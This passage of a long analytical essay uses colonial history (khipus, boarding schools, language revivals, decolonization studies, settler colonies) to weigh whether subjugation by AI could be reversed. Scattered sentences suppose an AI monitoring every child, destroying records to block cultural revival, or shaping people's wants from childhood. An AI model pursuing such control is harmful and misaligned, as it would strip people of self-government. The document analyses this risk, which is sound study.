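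Scholars also disagree about whether any khipus recorded language. Khipu Field Guide's *Khipu Decipherment* tested a large database of khipus using Benford's law. In many real-world sets of numbers, such as payments and populations, about 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. The test indicated that five-sixths of the khipus were accounts. The rest could be narratives, but the test cannot establish that they are.

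In the Peruvian village of San Juan de Collata, people guard a box of 487 cords that they say contain messages planning an eighteenth-century rebellion. Nobody alive can read them, according to Discover's *The Inka Empire Recorded Their World In Knotted Cords Called Khipu*. The skill survived much longer in Santiago de Anchucaya, where villagers used khipus for their accounts until the 1940s, Hyland writes in Scientific American.

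Inca officials were probably not the only people who made khipus, so the fall of their state may not explain why the knowledge of how to read them disappeared. WBHM's *A lock of hair may have just changed what we know* reports that Hyland's team analysed a 500-year-old khipu containing human hair, probably its maker's, and that the results suggested even commoners made khipus. The villagers of Anchucaya, who also made them, were certainly not Inca officials. The Church condemned khipus that it associated with idolatry, but Spanish officials accepted others as evidence in disputes over tribute. Much of the knowledge probably disappeared because paper became more useful and nobody wrote down how to read the cords before the last readers died.

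The knowledge of how to read khipus might still be recovered. Hyland has studied a nineteenth-century record that combines a khipu with alphabetic writing, and more finds of this kind might help scholars decipher khipus, as Landa's list helped them decipher Maya writing.

### Boarding schools

The United States and Canada tried to end native cultures by taking children from the people who practised them. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission of Canada's *Honouring the Truth, Reconciling for the Future* (2015) calls Canada's policy "cultural genocide", which it defines as destroying the structures and practices that let a group continue as a group.

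The American inquiry, led by Bryan Newland, then the US official responsible for Indian affairs, counted 417 schools that the federal government ran or supported between 1819 and 1969 (Newland 2024, *Federal Indian Boarding School Initiative Investigative Report*). Investigators identified 18,624 pupils by name, but the true number was higher. Staff gave children English names, cut their hair, drilled them like soldiers and punished them for speaking their own languages. The Hopi had stayed free of Spanish rule since 1680, but they could not stop American officials from taking their children. Soldiers took 104 of them to a boarding school in 1890. Four years later, cavalry arrested 19 Hopi leaders who refused to send more, and the government imprisoned them on Alcatraz for most of a year.

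The inquiry confirmed 973 deaths at the schools. The Washington Post then found 3,104, according to MPR News' *Washington Post reporter explains how they uncovered more Native children deaths* (2024). In Brangham and Hudgins' *Investigation reveals higher death toll at Native American boarding schools*, Post reporter Dana Hedgpeth explained the gap by saying that the government had searched only federal records, while the Post also used the work of outside researchers. Both totals are minimums. Newland (2022) had expected further research to find thousands or tens of thousands of deaths.

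At least 150,000 children attended Canada's residential schools, the last of which closed in the late 1990s. The commission found reports of 3,201 deaths, and tuberculosis caused nearly half of those with a recorded cause. The National Centre for Truth and Reconciliation's *Honouring a sacred commitment* (2025) reports that in September 2025 researchers verified another 1,143 names for the national register of dead pupils. Some of these children may already be counted among the unnamed deaths in the earlier total.

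The schools did lasting damage to languages because survivors did not pass them on to their children. Both inquiries heard from parents who refused to teach a language that had brought them beatings or shame. Mary Courchene told the Canadian commission that she came home from school at eleven and ordered her father to speak only English in the house.

The commission reports that the share of Aboriginal people in Canada with an Aboriginal first language fell from 26% in 1996 to 14.5% in 2011. The number of people with an Aboriginal first language stayed at roughly 200,000. The share fell because the population that censuses counted as Aboriginal grew from about 0.8 million to 1.4 million, partly because more people identified themselves that way. The languages were still in trouble, since a fast-growing population was adding hardly any new speakers, and 36% of the languages had speakers only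 in the great-grandparents' generation.

Boarding schools for Indigenous children in the United States and Canada stopped many families from passing on their languages, but the governments failed in their ultimate aim of assimilation. Newland said in the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Secretary Haaland Announces Major Milestones for Federal Indian Boarding School Initiative* (2024) that the assimilation policies had undeniably failed. The Canadian commission agrees that Canada's government failed, because the peoples it meant to absorb still exist.

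Parents limited the damage where they could. Many families kept their children at home before 1920, when Canadian officials gained the power to compel attendance. The school at Battleford, Saskatchewan, had room for 150 pupils but only 35 in 1915, and it closed two years later. A government needed buildings, staff and police to separate children from their parents' culture, and Canada never paid for enough of them to reach every child. An AI that could teach and monitor every child individually might not have that problem.

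### What survived Spanish rule

Spain ruled most of its native subjects much less closely, and several of their languages still have millions of speakers.

| Language | Approximate number of speakers | Main countries |
|---|---|---|
| Quechua (a group of related languages) | 6 to 10 million | Peru, Bolivia, Ecuador |
| Guaraní | 5 to 7 million | Paraguay |
| Maya languages (about 30) | 6 million | Guatemala, Mexico |
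| Nahuatl | 1.65 million | Mexico |

The Nahuatl figure comes from Mexico's 2020 census, and the others are broader estimates. Missionaries helped the largest languages survive by preaching in them. They also spread Nahuatl and Quechua to new areas, where these sometimes displaced smaller languages.

In Mexico, much of the shift to Spanish happened after Spain had left. Native people were about 60% of the population around 1810, and most of them spoke native languages. By 1930 only about 16% of Mexicans spoke one, and by 2020 about 6%. Independent Mexico built schools and roads that reached villages the colonial government had mostly left alone, and many of its educators saw native languages as an obstacle to progress until well into the twentieth century. Independence did not bring cultural recovery for Mexico's native peoples, and it probably sped up the loss of their languages.

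Guaraní survived because the colonists' descendants came to speak it too. Most Paraguayans speak it, and it has been an official language since 1992, but only about 2% of the population counts as Indigenous.

Native religions lost their temples and full-time priests quickly, but practices that a household or village could carry on alone often lasted. The Maya whom Landa punished had accepted baptism without giving up their old gods. The Maya of highland Guatemala still have daykeepers, ritual specialists who follow a sacred calendar of 260 days. The same calendar organizes many of the almanacs in the surviving Maya books. Many daykeepers are also Catholics, and in the Andes, people who attend Mass also make offerings to Pachamama, the earth mother.

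Older practices sometimes outlasted an outright ban. Canada outlawed the potlatch, a ceremony of feasting and gift-giving on the Pacific coast, from 1885 to 1951. Some families held potlatches in secret, so some people still knew how to conduct one when the ban ended.

### Two language revivals

The last fluent speakers of Wampanoag had died about 150 years before the Wampanoag of Massachusetts decided to revive their language. Jessie Little Doe Baird, a member of the Mashpee Wampanoag tribe who then had no training in linguistics, co-founded a project to bring it back in 1993. She went on to take a master's degree at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where she worked out a grammar. The Saturday Evening Post's *Bringing a Language Back from the Dead* (2025) says she used the many deeds and other legal papers the Wampanoag left after they took up writing in the seventeenth century,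 along with a complete Bible that the missionary John Eliot had printed in the 1660s. Where these texts did not show how the language worked, Baird compared it with its living relatives in the Algonquian family.

The project's dictionary passed 10,000 words. Baird's daughter Mae, born in 2004, grew up speaking Wampanoag and became the language's first native speaker in more than a century. According to New America's *Native Language Reclamation Through Early Childhood Education* (2022), the project opened an immersion school in 2016 for children aged three to ten. At least 500 people have taken the project's classes, but in late 2025 Baird thought only about nine could teach others. Leanne Hinton, a linguist who has worked on several revivals, doubts that whole communities will ever speak such languages again. She expects a few people in each generation to specialize in them and keep them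 available to the rest.

Eliot wanted to replace the Wampanoag religion, but he had to write the language down to do it, and centuries later his Bible helped the Wampanoag undo part of the damage. An AI that already knew every human language would not need to make such records, but to prevent a revival it would have to find and destroy an enormous number of existing ones.

Hawaiian was in less desperate condition. After settlers overthrew the Hawaiian monarchy in 1893, the new government made English the language of schooling, and by the early 1980s very few children spoke Hawaiian. But some elders still did, and it remained the everyday language on one small island, Niʻihau. Activists copied a Māori preschool programme from New Zealand in which fluent adults spoke only Māori to small children. The Hawaiʻi State Department of Education dates the first Hawaiian preschool of this kind to 1984.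 Two years later, parents lobbied the state legislature to extend the teaching to public schools.

The public programme grew from two sites in 1987 to 33 sites. Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Hawaiian immersion education leaders need more funding, staff to grow the program* (2025) puts enrolment at just over 2,600, up 67% in ten years. That is under 2% of the state's public school pupils. The Maui News' *Report shows use of Hawaiian language growing at home* (2025) reports that more pupils are speaking Hawaiian at home, and a teacher on Maui told the paper that some former pupils have now enrolled their own children. Use at home matters more than enrolment, because a language that depends on schools is at risk whenever their funding is cut.

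The main obstacle is a shortage of teachers. Ka Wai Ola's *From Speaker to Teacher* says the programme needs about 100, up from 59 a decade ago. Civil Beat's *Hawaiian Language Schools Grow As DOE Shrinks. There's One Big Problem* (2026) reports that the two main university campuses produced only 12 in a year. The state has a constitutional duty to give families access to Hawaiian immersion, and plaintiffs in two lawsuits filed in August 2025 argue that waiting lists and a lack of nearby schools violate it.

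### Whether a changed culture has recovered

Figures on the Māori programme that the Hawaiians copied support opposite conclusions. New Zealand's 2023 census counted a record 213,849 speakers of Māori, but the proportion of Māori who speak it has been falling, according to *State of Te Reo Māori*. One person interviewed by the broadcaster RNZ (2024) compared the present with 1769, when Captain Cook arrived and every Māori spoke the language. Kirikowhai Mikaere, who works for a Māori data organization, recommended looking at the number of speakers instead, because the Māori population has grown so much and the census has changed its methods.

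This stems from a disagreement about what cultural recovery is. On one view, a culture has recovered to the extent that it has returned to its state before the conquest. The comparison with 1769 fits this view, and so does the complaint that a revived language with English habits of speech is not authentic. On the other view, a people has recovered when it has the power to decide what its culture will be now. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the Canadian commission quotes, is closer to this second view. Its Article 13 recognizes a right to "revitalize, use, develop and transmit" languages and traditions, and developing traditions changes them.

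Measuring how much of a people's earlier culture has returned is a good way to find out what conquest destroyed, but a poor test of whether subjugation has ended. A free people's culture changes too, as the Comanches' did when they took up horses. A Mexican village in 1700 that spoke Nahuatl and kept many of its old customs would score well on this measure while still under Spanish rule. If reversing subjugation required restoring everything, the burning at Maní alone would have made the subjugation of the Maya irreversible, whatever happened to them politically afterwards.

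The power test avoids these problems but has a different one, because rulers can change what people want. No teacher ordered Courchene to tell her father to speak English, but her school had taught her to be ashamed of her parents. If her community had later voted to give up its language, it would be hard to call that a free decision. An AI that influenced people from childhood might leave them content with a culture it had designed.

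The test should therefore be whether people could change course if they came to want something else. This requires more than a ruler's permission to hold ceremonies or teach a language, since the ruler could withdraw it. Hawaiian parents partly meet this test because they created an alternative to English schooling and can sue the state for more of it, but they still depend on the state for money and teachers. By this standard, a people can end its subjugation even if some of its losses are permanent. The Maya, for example, could regain self-government without recovering any of their burned histories.

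## Why the colonial empires ended

Between 1776 and 1825, settlers and creoles in most of the Americas broke away from the empires' home countries but kept their own power over native and enslaved people. In Mexico, for example, creoles took over from Spain. In most of Asia and Africa after 1945, the colonized majority took over the state. Wars between the great powers helped end colonial rule in both periods, but mass nationalist parties did so only after 1900.

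### Settlers who broke away

The American rebels of 1776 wanted, among other things, more freedom to take native land. In 1763 Britain had forbidden them to settle west of the Appalachians, partly to avoid paying for more wars with the peoples who lived there. The rebels won with substantial help from France, whose fleet trapped a British army at Yorktown in 1781. Independence removed the British limit on settlement, which left many native peoples worse off.

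In Spanish America, the break began with a crisis in Spain. In 1808 Napoleon forced King Charles IV and his son Ferdinand to give up the throne and made his brother king. Officials in the colonies no longer knew whom to obey. Creoles in Caracas, Buenos Aires and other cities set up their own governments, most of which claimed to be acting for Ferdinand.

Spain's empire survived the invasion of Spain, but mutiny and defection among its own forces later brought it down. Ferdinand regained his throne in 1814, sent about 10,000 soldiers across the Atlantic, and by the end of 1816 had recovered most of his mainland colonies, though not Argentina or Paraguay. He then assembled another army near Cádiz, but in January 1820 it mutinied instead of sailing and made him accept a liberal constitution. The new government in Madrid threatened the privileges of the Church and the army in Mexico, which helps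 explain why Iturbide changed sides. In Peru, the last large royal army surrendered in December 1824.

Creoles had reason to hesitate about independence, because Spanish rule also protected them from the native and enslaved majority. In Peru, where many Creoles remembered the revolt of Túpac Amaru, armies from Chile, Argentina and Colombia did much of the fighting for independence. In Brazil, the heir to the Portuguese throne declared independence in 1822 and became emperor, and slavery continued until 1888.

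*Rethinking the End of Empire* stresses the role of self-interested local elites and great powers in the change from empires to nation-states. Spanish America fits this account well, since its elite abandoned the empire largely to protect or improve its own position.

### Haiti

Haiti was the exception, because enslaved people won its revolution. As the French colony of Saint-Domingue, it had about 500,000 enslaved people, some 30,000 whites and a similar number of free people of African or mixed descent. Plantation work killed people so fast that owners kept importing more. By 1791 most enslaved adults had come from Africa, and some had experience of war there.

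The revolt began that August, while the free population was fighting over what the French Revolution meant for the colony. In 1793 Britain and Spain went to war with France, and both invaded the colony. All three powers needed soldiers, so the rebels could bargain, even though none of the powers had set out to free anyone. French commissioners who were short of troops offered freedom in return for support, and in February 1794 the government in Paris abolished slavery in all French colonies. Toussaint Louverture, a rebel commander who had been fighting for Spain, switched to the French side that spring. The British gave up in 1798, after sending roughly 20,000 soldiers and losing more than half of them, mostly to yellow fever.

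Napoleon tried to reverse all this. In 1802 he sent a large army under his brother-in-law, Charles Leclerc. Several of Louverture's generals went over to Leclerc, who shipped Louverture to a French prison, where he died. Then yellow fever began to destroy the French army, and news came that France was restoring slavery on Guadeloupe. The generals changed sides again. Leclerc died of the fever in November 1802. War with Britain resumed the following May, the Royal Navy cut off French supplies, and the remaining French troops left at the end of the year. Jean-Jacques Dessalines declared Haiti independent on 1 January 1804.

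Disease had weakened the defenders of Mexico and Peru, but in Haiti it mainly killed the invaders. Many of the rebels had probably caught yellow fever as children and become immune. Yellow fever can't be the whole explanation, though, because it killed European soldiers all over the Caribbean and no other slave revolt there took over a state. The Haitians also greatly outnumbered their masters, had ten years of military experience by the time Leclerc arrived, and faced enemies who were fighting one another.

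The wars that won Haiti its independence killed a large part of the population. In 1825 France sent warships to demand 150 million francs in compensation for the former slaveholders. It later reduced the sum, but Haiti spent generations paying it and the loans taken out to cover it.

### Measuring when empires ended

Any cause can look decisive in an individual case, so some sociologists have used event-history analysis. They follow many territories year by year and look for circumstances that raise the hazard rate, which here is the chance that a regime still standing at the start of a year falls during it.

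Strang (1991), in *Global Patterns of Decolonization, 1500-1987*, applied the method to the Western overseas empires. A colony's chance of breaking away in a given year varied greatly from one historical period to another but hardly at all with the colony's age, so a 200-year-old colony was about as likely to break away as a 20-year-old one. Strang infers that the main causes lay outside the colonies.

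That inference is a little too quick, because an internal cause would produce the same pattern if nationalist parties appeared in many colonies during the same decades. But the result counts equally against the idea that colonial rule weakens with time and the idea that it strengthens until nobody can remove it.

Wimmer and Feinstein's *The Rise of the Nation-State across the World, 1816 to 2001* uses a broader sample. It follows the territories of 145 of today's states from 1816 until each became a nation-state, defined as a state that controls its own foreign policy and claims in its constitution to rule in the name of a nation of equal citizens. By 2001, 139 of the territories had become nation-states, some more than once. This is a rate of roughly 1% a year among territories that had not yet become nation-states.

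The following figures come from converting the coefficients of their main model into odds:

| Circumstance | Odds of becoming a nation-state that year |
|---|---|
| A national organization exists | About 3 times as high |
| One more new nation-state next door in the past five years | 67% higher |
| One more war in the territory in the previous year | 62% higher |
| One more war elsewhere in the empire in the previous year | 35% higher |
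| One more new nation-state in the same empire in the past five years | 13% higher |

The last effect is small for each departure but adds up when an empire is breaking apart. Ten departures in five years would more than triple each remaining territory's odds of leaving.

Wimmer and Feinstein also tested the effect of direct rule, which they measured by government spending per person. Michael Hechter's theory, which seemed to fit the revolt of Túpac Amaru, implies that more direct rule should provoke more demands for independence. Wimmer and Feinstein found the opposite, but mainly because a few rich Middle Eastern monarchies spend heavily and have never become nation-states, so the result is weak evidence about colonies.

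The study's definition of success is a bigger problem for anyone interested in conquered peoples. It counts Mexico, where Creoles of Spanish descent took power, the same as Ghana, where the colonized population did. It also counts dictatorships that claim to rule for the people. Because the study starts from today's states, it leaves out peoples who have no state, such as the Kurds and the Tibetans. It is good evidence about when empires gave up control, but much weaker evidence about who benefited.

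### War and rival powers

The Second World War weakened several empires' hold on their colonies, as Napoleon's invasion of Spain had weakened Spain's. Germany occupied the Netherlands, Belgium and much of France in 1940. By the middle of 1942 Japan had taken Malaya, most of Burma and the Dutch East Indies, which showed millions of colonized people that Europeans could lose. In the East Indies, nationalists led by Sukarno declared Indonesia independent on 17 August 1945, two days after Japan announced its surrender and before many Allied troops had arrived.

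The Dutch sent more than 100,000 soldiers to Indonesia and retook most of the towns. They gave up in 1949 largely because the United States, which had begun to see the Indonesian republic as a barrier to communism, threatened to withhold aid that the Netherlands needed for rebuilding. The United States used financial pressure again in 1956, after Britain and France invaded Egypt to regain control of the Suez Canal. It refused to help Britain defend the pound until they withdrew, which they soon did.

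War can enlarge an empire as well as shrink it. Britain and France came out of the First World War deep in debt but with more territory, because the victors divided up Germany's colonies and much of the Ottoman Middle East. *Decolonization* (Jansen and Osterhammel 2017) still begins the long history of decolonization in the years after that war, when anticolonial unrest grew, but places the decisive phase in the three decades after 1945. By then the United States and the Soviet Union were both much stronger than the old colonial powers, and each had reasons to want those empires gone.

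A revolt could fail and still help other colonies gain independence. Britain defeated the Mau Mau rebels in Kenya and the communist insurgents in Malaya, but Wimmer and Feinstein think both wars made Britain less willing to hold its other colonies and hastened Ghana's independence in 1957. They also think the wars in Algeria and Cameroon made France less willing to resist independence in West Africa.

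### The cost of repression

States used to beat insurgents most of the time. *Rage Against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson, 2009) covers 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths and rebels who fought as guerrillas. Great powers won 81% of their wars against insurgents before the First World War but only 40% afterwards. For other states, the figure fell from 80% to 33%.

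Lyall and Wilson blame a change in how armies were supplied, moved and housed. Nineteenth-century soldiers bought or stole their food from local people. In the process they picked up local languages, learned who disliked whom, and could often tell rebels from bystanders. Twentieth-century armies brought fuel and spare parts from home, travelled in vehicles and slept on guarded bases. They knew less about local people, so they punished bystanders along with rebels and drove more people to join the rebels.

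Among wars after 1917, states in the most mechanized group were about 50% less likely to win than those in the least mechanized group, other things being equal, with an uncertainty range of 7% to 89%. Foreign help made a bigger difference. When rebels had both material aid and a refuge across a border, the state's chance of winning fell by 87%. Foreign occupiers were 59% less likely to win than home governments, but before 1918 being a foreign occupier made no detectable difference.

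The spread of nationalism could explain the occupiers' new disadvantage at least as well as mechanization could. Armies acquired trucks and tanks in the same decades that nationalist movements grew, new states offered refuges and the superpowers supplied rifles, so a comparison of wars can't fully separate the effects of these changes. But the fall in the win rate is probably real. Lyall and Wilson acknowledge that they are missing many nineteenth-century wars, especially those in which a state wiped out the rebels, and adding them would make the earlier win rate even higher.

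A government that was willing to pay for an expensive war could keep fighting for a long time. Portugal, a dictatorship, began fighting rebels in Angola in 1961 and was soon at war in Mozambique and Guinea as well. In the later years, the wars took around 40% of the government's budget. Portugal's rulers never gave in, but army officers who were tired of the wars overthrew them in April 1974, and all of the country's African colonies were independent by the end of 1975.

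Colonies had also become less valuable to the countries that ruled them. In 1957 the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, asked officials for something like a profit-and-loss account of the colonies. They reported that the economic arguments for keeping the colonies and for letting them go were about evenly balanced. Britain could still buy rubber from Malaya after independence, without having to govern it.

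### Schools, weapons and organization

Colonial governments needed clerks, teachers and interpreters, so they educated some of their subjects. The political scientist Benedict Anderson influentially argued that mass literacy in everyday languages let people imagine themselves as members of a nation. He also argued that local officials who could never be promoted beyond their own province came to resent the empire and to think of the province as a country.

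Wimmer and Feinstein tested both ideas. They found no reliable effect of literacy, and territories that matched a province or state were no more likely than others to become nation-states. But a literacy rate is a poor measure of what schooling did for leaders, because a few thousand educated people could lead a movement in a country where most people could not read. Gandhi, Jawaharlal Nehru and Muhammad Ali Jinnah all trained as lawyers in London, and Ho Chi Minh became a communist in France.

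The gap in weapons also narrowed. At Omdurman in 1898, a British and Egyptian army with machine guns and artillery killed about 10,000 Sudanese in a morning and lost fewer than 50 men. In 1954 Ho's forces dragged heavy guns, many of them supplied by China, into the hills above the French base at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam and captured the base. The Vietnamese did not need to match French industry because a neighboring ally could supply them with weapons.

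Of these three causes, organization has the strongest statistical support. Parties and congresses gave discontented people leaders, money and a way to act together across a colony. The odds of independence also rose slightly with each year that such an organization had existed. Part of the link may run the other way, since people are more likely to found a nationalist party when they think the empire might yield. Independence could still take decades. The Indian National Congress first met in 1885, 62 years before India became independent.

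### India: when the helpers might stop helping

Britain governed India mainly through Indians. By the end of the Second World War, Indians filled about half the posts in the Indian Civil Service and nearly all those in the police, and about 2.5 million had served in the army. From 1920, Gandhi turned Congress into a mass movement that sought to exploit this dependence. Its members gave up government posts, boycotted British cloth and the courts, refused to pay some taxes, and went to prison in large numbers.

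For a long time this was not enough. Britain made concessions, including elected provincial governments under a 1935 law, but kept control of the army and foreign policy. In August 1942, with the Japanese army in Burma, Congress demanded that Britain leave at once. The government arrested the Congress leaders overnight. Crowds tore up railway lines and attacked police stations. The authorities deployed dozens of battalions, arrested tens of thousands of people, and crushed the rising within weeks. Most Indian policemen and soldiers obeyed their orders.

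By 1945, British officials doubted that Indian soldiers and police would suppress another revolt as they had in 1942. Late that year the British tried officers of the Indian National Army, a force of mostly captured soldiers that had fought alongside Japan, and huge crowds turned out to support them. In February 1946 some 20,000 sailors of the Royal Indian Navy mutinied. The civil service had recruited almost no Britons during the war, British conscripts wanted to go home, and Britain owed India more than £1 billion for wartime supplies and services. The viceroy, Lord Wavell, drew up a plan to withdraw province by province because he did not think the administration could hold the country much beyond early 1948.

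The Labour government elected in 1945 was also more willing to leave than its predecessor. It is hard to say how much choice it had. A large enough army from Britain might have held India for some more years, but few British voters would have supported sending one. British rule ended on 15 August 1947, when the country was divided into India and Pakistan. At least 12 million people fled across the new borders, and estimates of the dead range from a few hundred thousand to two million. Burma and Ceylon became independent within six months.

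### Algeria: when the ruler gave up a war it was winning

France depended much less on its Algerian subjects. It had invaded in 1830 and treated the north of the country as part of France, and nearly a million European settlers lived there among about nine million Muslims. The National Liberation Front (FLN) began its war for independence in November 1954. France sent conscripts and eventually kept more than 400,000 soldiers in Algeria.

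The French were succeeding militarily in Algeria. Paratroopers broke the FLN's network in Algiers in 1957, routinely using torture. An electrified barrier along the Tunisian border blocked most of the rebels' supplies and recruits, and the army forced about two million villagers into guarded settlements. By 1960 the FLN had few effective units left inside the country. Lyall and Wilson cite the war as an example of how rebels who can do little on the battlefield can still win by influencing politics in the enemy's home country.

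In May 1958 settlers and officers who feared that Paris would negotiate seized control in Algiers, and the crisis brought down the French government and returned Charles de Gaulle to power. They expected him to keep Algeria French, but he came to think that the war was damaging the army and France's standing abroad, and he did not want to absorb nine million Muslims as full citizens. In 1959 he offered Algerians self-determination, and in January 1961 about 75% of voters approved. Four retired generals tried to seize power that April, but most of the conscripts refused to follow them and the attempt collapsed within days. Algeria became independent in July 1962. Most of the settlers fled, and the victors killed many thousands of the Algerians who had fought for France.

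Britain was losing the means to rule India, while France still had the means to rule Algeria but no longer wanted to use them. A dictatorship with the same army might have stayed much longer, as Portugal did in Africa. An outcome like Algeria's depends on the ruler being able to change its mind, or on other people in the ruling country being able to change it.

Statistical studies suggest that power helped empires less as time went on. In Lyall and Wilson's data, more powerful states were more likely to beat insurgents before 1918, but not clearly so afterwards. Wimmer and Feinstein found that an empire's share of world military and economic power generally helped it to keep its territories, but the effect was only borderline after 1914. They suggest that a lack of will to use power may explain the French and British withdrawal from Africa around 1960 and the Soviet collapse in 1991. For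 the Soviet case, they also allow that yearly data may be too coarse to show how weak Moscow had become at home.

### Opinion at home and abroad

Strang argues that broader citizenship in the colonizing country promotes decolonization. Rulers who base their authority on the consent of equal citizens will struggle to justify denying millions of subjects the vote. They can give the colonized full citizenship or independence, and few French or British voters wanted a parliament in which colonial subjects formed the majority.

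This is plausible, but the evidence conflicts. Wimmer and Feinstein found that territories under democratic rulers were no more likely to become nation-states. Lyall and Wilson found no link between democracy and defeat by insurgents over the whole period from 1800, though more democratic states did do worse after 1945. Voters may turn against a costly war but ignore a quiet colony for generations, which would reconcile these results. In the 1880s, Britain gave more of its people at home the vote while it joined in the conquest of Africa.

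Scholars also disagree about the role of international norms. In December 1960 the United Nations General Assembly adopted Resolution 1514, which called for a rapid end to colonialism and rejected lack of preparation as a reason for delay. Eighty-nine states voted in favour and none against, though Britain, France, Portugal, the United States and five others abstained. Wimmer and Feinstein report that an earlier study by Strang, covering 1870 to 1987, found that decolonization sped up after the resolution.

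The timing suggests that the resolution was at least partly an effect of decolonization. All seventeen African countries that gained independence in 1960 did so before the vote, and many of them voted for it. Strang also found that colonies were more likely to become independent as more colonies around the world had already done so. According to Wimmer and Feinstein, that result disappears when the years after 1955 are excluded, so it depends on the decolonization of Africa. In their own data, nation-states spread between neighbours and within empires, but not through general worldwide pressure.

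They do find that the hazard rate rose steeply after 1945, but they do not credit the United Nations. American power, the growth of the world economy and the falling popularity of empire in Britain and France could each account for the rise. These all changed at about the same time, so a statistical model is unlikely to separate their effects convincingly. Norms probably had the most effect on the last holdouts. Foreign condemnation of Portugal and the white government of Rhodesia brought arms for their enemies and, in Rhodesia's case, economic sanctions.

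### Dozens of cases or only a few?

The 80-odd colonies that have become independent since 1945 are weaker evidence that subjugation can be reversed than 80 separate cases would be. For example, 14 of the 17 African countries that gained independence in 1960 had been under French rule, and their independence largely resulted from one change in French policy.

Under a standard formula, *n* cases that all have the same correlation *r* with one another contain about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent cases. Eighty colonies would be worth about nine independent cases if the correlation were 0.1 and about two if it were 0.5. Nobody knows the value of *r* for decolonization, but it can't be close to zero, because the same war weakened most of the rulers and the same two superpowers pressed them to leave.

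The statistical studies only partly solve this problem. Wimmer and Feinstein adjust for the similarity between one year and the next in a single territory, such as Senegal, and they count recent departures from the same empire. They do not adjust for other shocks that hit territories such as Senegal and Mali in the same year, so their results are probably less certain than they look.

Counting the whole wave as a single case would go too far the other way. Portugal faced the same norms and the same superpowers as France but held on for 15 years longer, so these common pressures alone did not determine when an empire ended. Wimmer and Feinstein also found that war, organization and imitation had broadly similar effects before and after 1914, and that no empire stood out once they took these into account. A fair list of separate cases might include British North America, Haiti, Spanish America,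 the wave after 1945, Portuguese Africa and the Soviet Union. Even these share some causes, since the wars of the French Revolution and Napoleon helped bring about independence in both Haiti and Spanish America.

The hopeful argument about AI relies on the premise that most colonial rulers eventually lost control. The premise is true, but it rests on perhaps half a dozen loosely connected breakdowns, which is far too few to estimate how often subjugation ends. They are more useful as examples of how it can end. Most of them had several causes at once, and each cause depended on some weakness or need of the ruler:

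| Cause | Clear example | What it required of the ruler |
|---|---|---|
| War that weakened the metropole | Spain in 1808; the Netherlands in 1940 | A home base that an enemy could invade, or finances that a war could ruin |
| Rival powers | France's help to the American rebels; US pressure on the Dutch | Rivals strong enough to arm rebels or punish the ruler |
| Defection by the ruler's own agents | Iturbide in Mexico, 1821; Portuguese officers, 1974 | Agents with interests of their own and enough power to act on them |
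| Disease among its troops | Haiti, 1802–1803 | Soldiers who could fall ill and were hard to replace |
| Rising cost of repression | Portugal's African wars, 1961–1974 | Limited money and soldiers, and other uses for them |
| Dependence on colonized soldiers, workers and officials | India, 1945–1947 | A need for work that its subjects could refuse to do |
| Spread of weapons and schooling | Vietnam, 1954 | Weapons and skills that its subjects could obtain and use against it |
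| Nationalist organization | The Indian National Congress | Too little knowledge or will to break up opposition before it grew |
| Opposition at home | France during the Algerian war | Members of the ruling group who could change their minds and change its policy |
| International norms | Sanctions on Rhodesia | A need for trade, allies or approval from outsiders who objected |

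## Peoples who did not regain independence

The history of the Sioux, the Mapuche and the Aboriginal Tasmanians is the best colonial evidence that subjugation can last. They still live in states that settlers founded, and decolonization after 1945 did almost nothing for the indigenous peoples of those states. British officials could go home when Britain gave up India, but most white Americans, Australians and Chileans had no other home, and by 1900 they far outnumbered the peoples whose land they lived on.

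### Land or labour

The historian Patrick Wolfe argued in *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (2006) that conquered peoples fare very differently when the conqueror wants their land. Rulers valued extractive colonies, such as Peru, mainly for the labour, taxes or goods of the people already there. In settler colonies, such as Tasmania, they mainly wanted land, and settlers replaced or outnumbered the existing population.

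Settlers mean to stay, so anyone already living on the land is in their way. Wolfe concludes that settlers tend to eliminate native peoples as separate societies, though not always by killing them. They have also driven people across frontiers, split communal land into private plots, taken children away and absorbed native people as citizens. Wolfe calls invasion "a structure not an event" because settlers still want to keep the land after the fighting stops, so the pressure on native peoples continues.

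American ideas about race differed depending on whether colonists wanted a people's labour or their land. A slave's children made the owner richer, so Americans came to count anyone with any African ancestry as Black. More Native Americans meant more people with a claim to land, so officials measured fractions of Native ancestry, and descendants of mixed marriages could stop counting as Native.

According to Wolfe's *The Settler Complex* (2013), colonists usually tried at first to make Native people work for them, but they usually gave up because the workers died of imported diseases or escaped to relatives nearby. It also made little sense to rely on people the settlers wanted to remove. The founder of New Orleans proposed exchanging local Native people for Africans enslaved in the Caribbean, because neither group could easily escape in a strange country. Wolfe treats Andean mining as an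 exception.

Wolfe also thinks native rights depended on rivalry between conquerors. Britain, France and Spain competed for native allies in North America, so they signed treaties that recognized native nations. Britain had no serious rival in Australia and signed none. Even in North America, according to a scholar Wolfe quotes, the "American right to buy always superseded the Indian right not to sell." Each European power claimed the sole right to buy land within its own territory, and squatters often moved in before any sale.

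Wolfe's idea of elimination is too broad to test easily. If massacre and granting citizenship both count as elimination, hardly anything a settler government does could count against the theory. It is more useful to claim only that conquerors have less reason to keep a people alive and in place when they want its land and can find other workers.

### Four hard cases

In South Africa, colonists displaced some peoples and relied on the labour of others. Dutch settlers and their descendants took the pastures of the Khoikhoi in the west and hunted down many of the San. Further east, Africans were far more numerous, and after gold was discovered in 1886, mine owners needed hundreds of thousands of them as workers. The government also wanted their land. A 1913 law restricted African landownership to about 7% of the country, later raised to about 13%, and the lack of land pushed men into working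 for wages.

White people never made up much more than a fifth of South Africa's population, and their economy could not run without Black workers. In 1992, after years of strikes, unrest and foreign sanctions, 69% of white voters backed negotiations to end white rule. The Black majority won power in the 1994 election, but most of the land did not change hands. A government audit in 2017 found that white people still owned 72% of individually owned farmland.

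In Algeria, settlers took much of the best farmland, and war, famine and disease killed a large part of the population in the first decades of French rule. But the settlers never outnumbered the Muslims, whom they employed as farm workers. The settlers couldn't hold the country without the French army, and most left in 1962.

New Zealand fits Wolfe's account better. British settlers outnumbered the Māori by 1858. After wars in the 1860s, the government confiscated more than a million hectares, and a new land court made much of the rest easier to buy. Māori owned about 80% of the North Island in 1860 and 27% by 1910. Even so, Māori had four seats in parliament from 1867. They had signed the Treaty of Waitangi with Britain in 1840, when they were much the stronger party in the islands. They had also fought well enough to make further war expensive.

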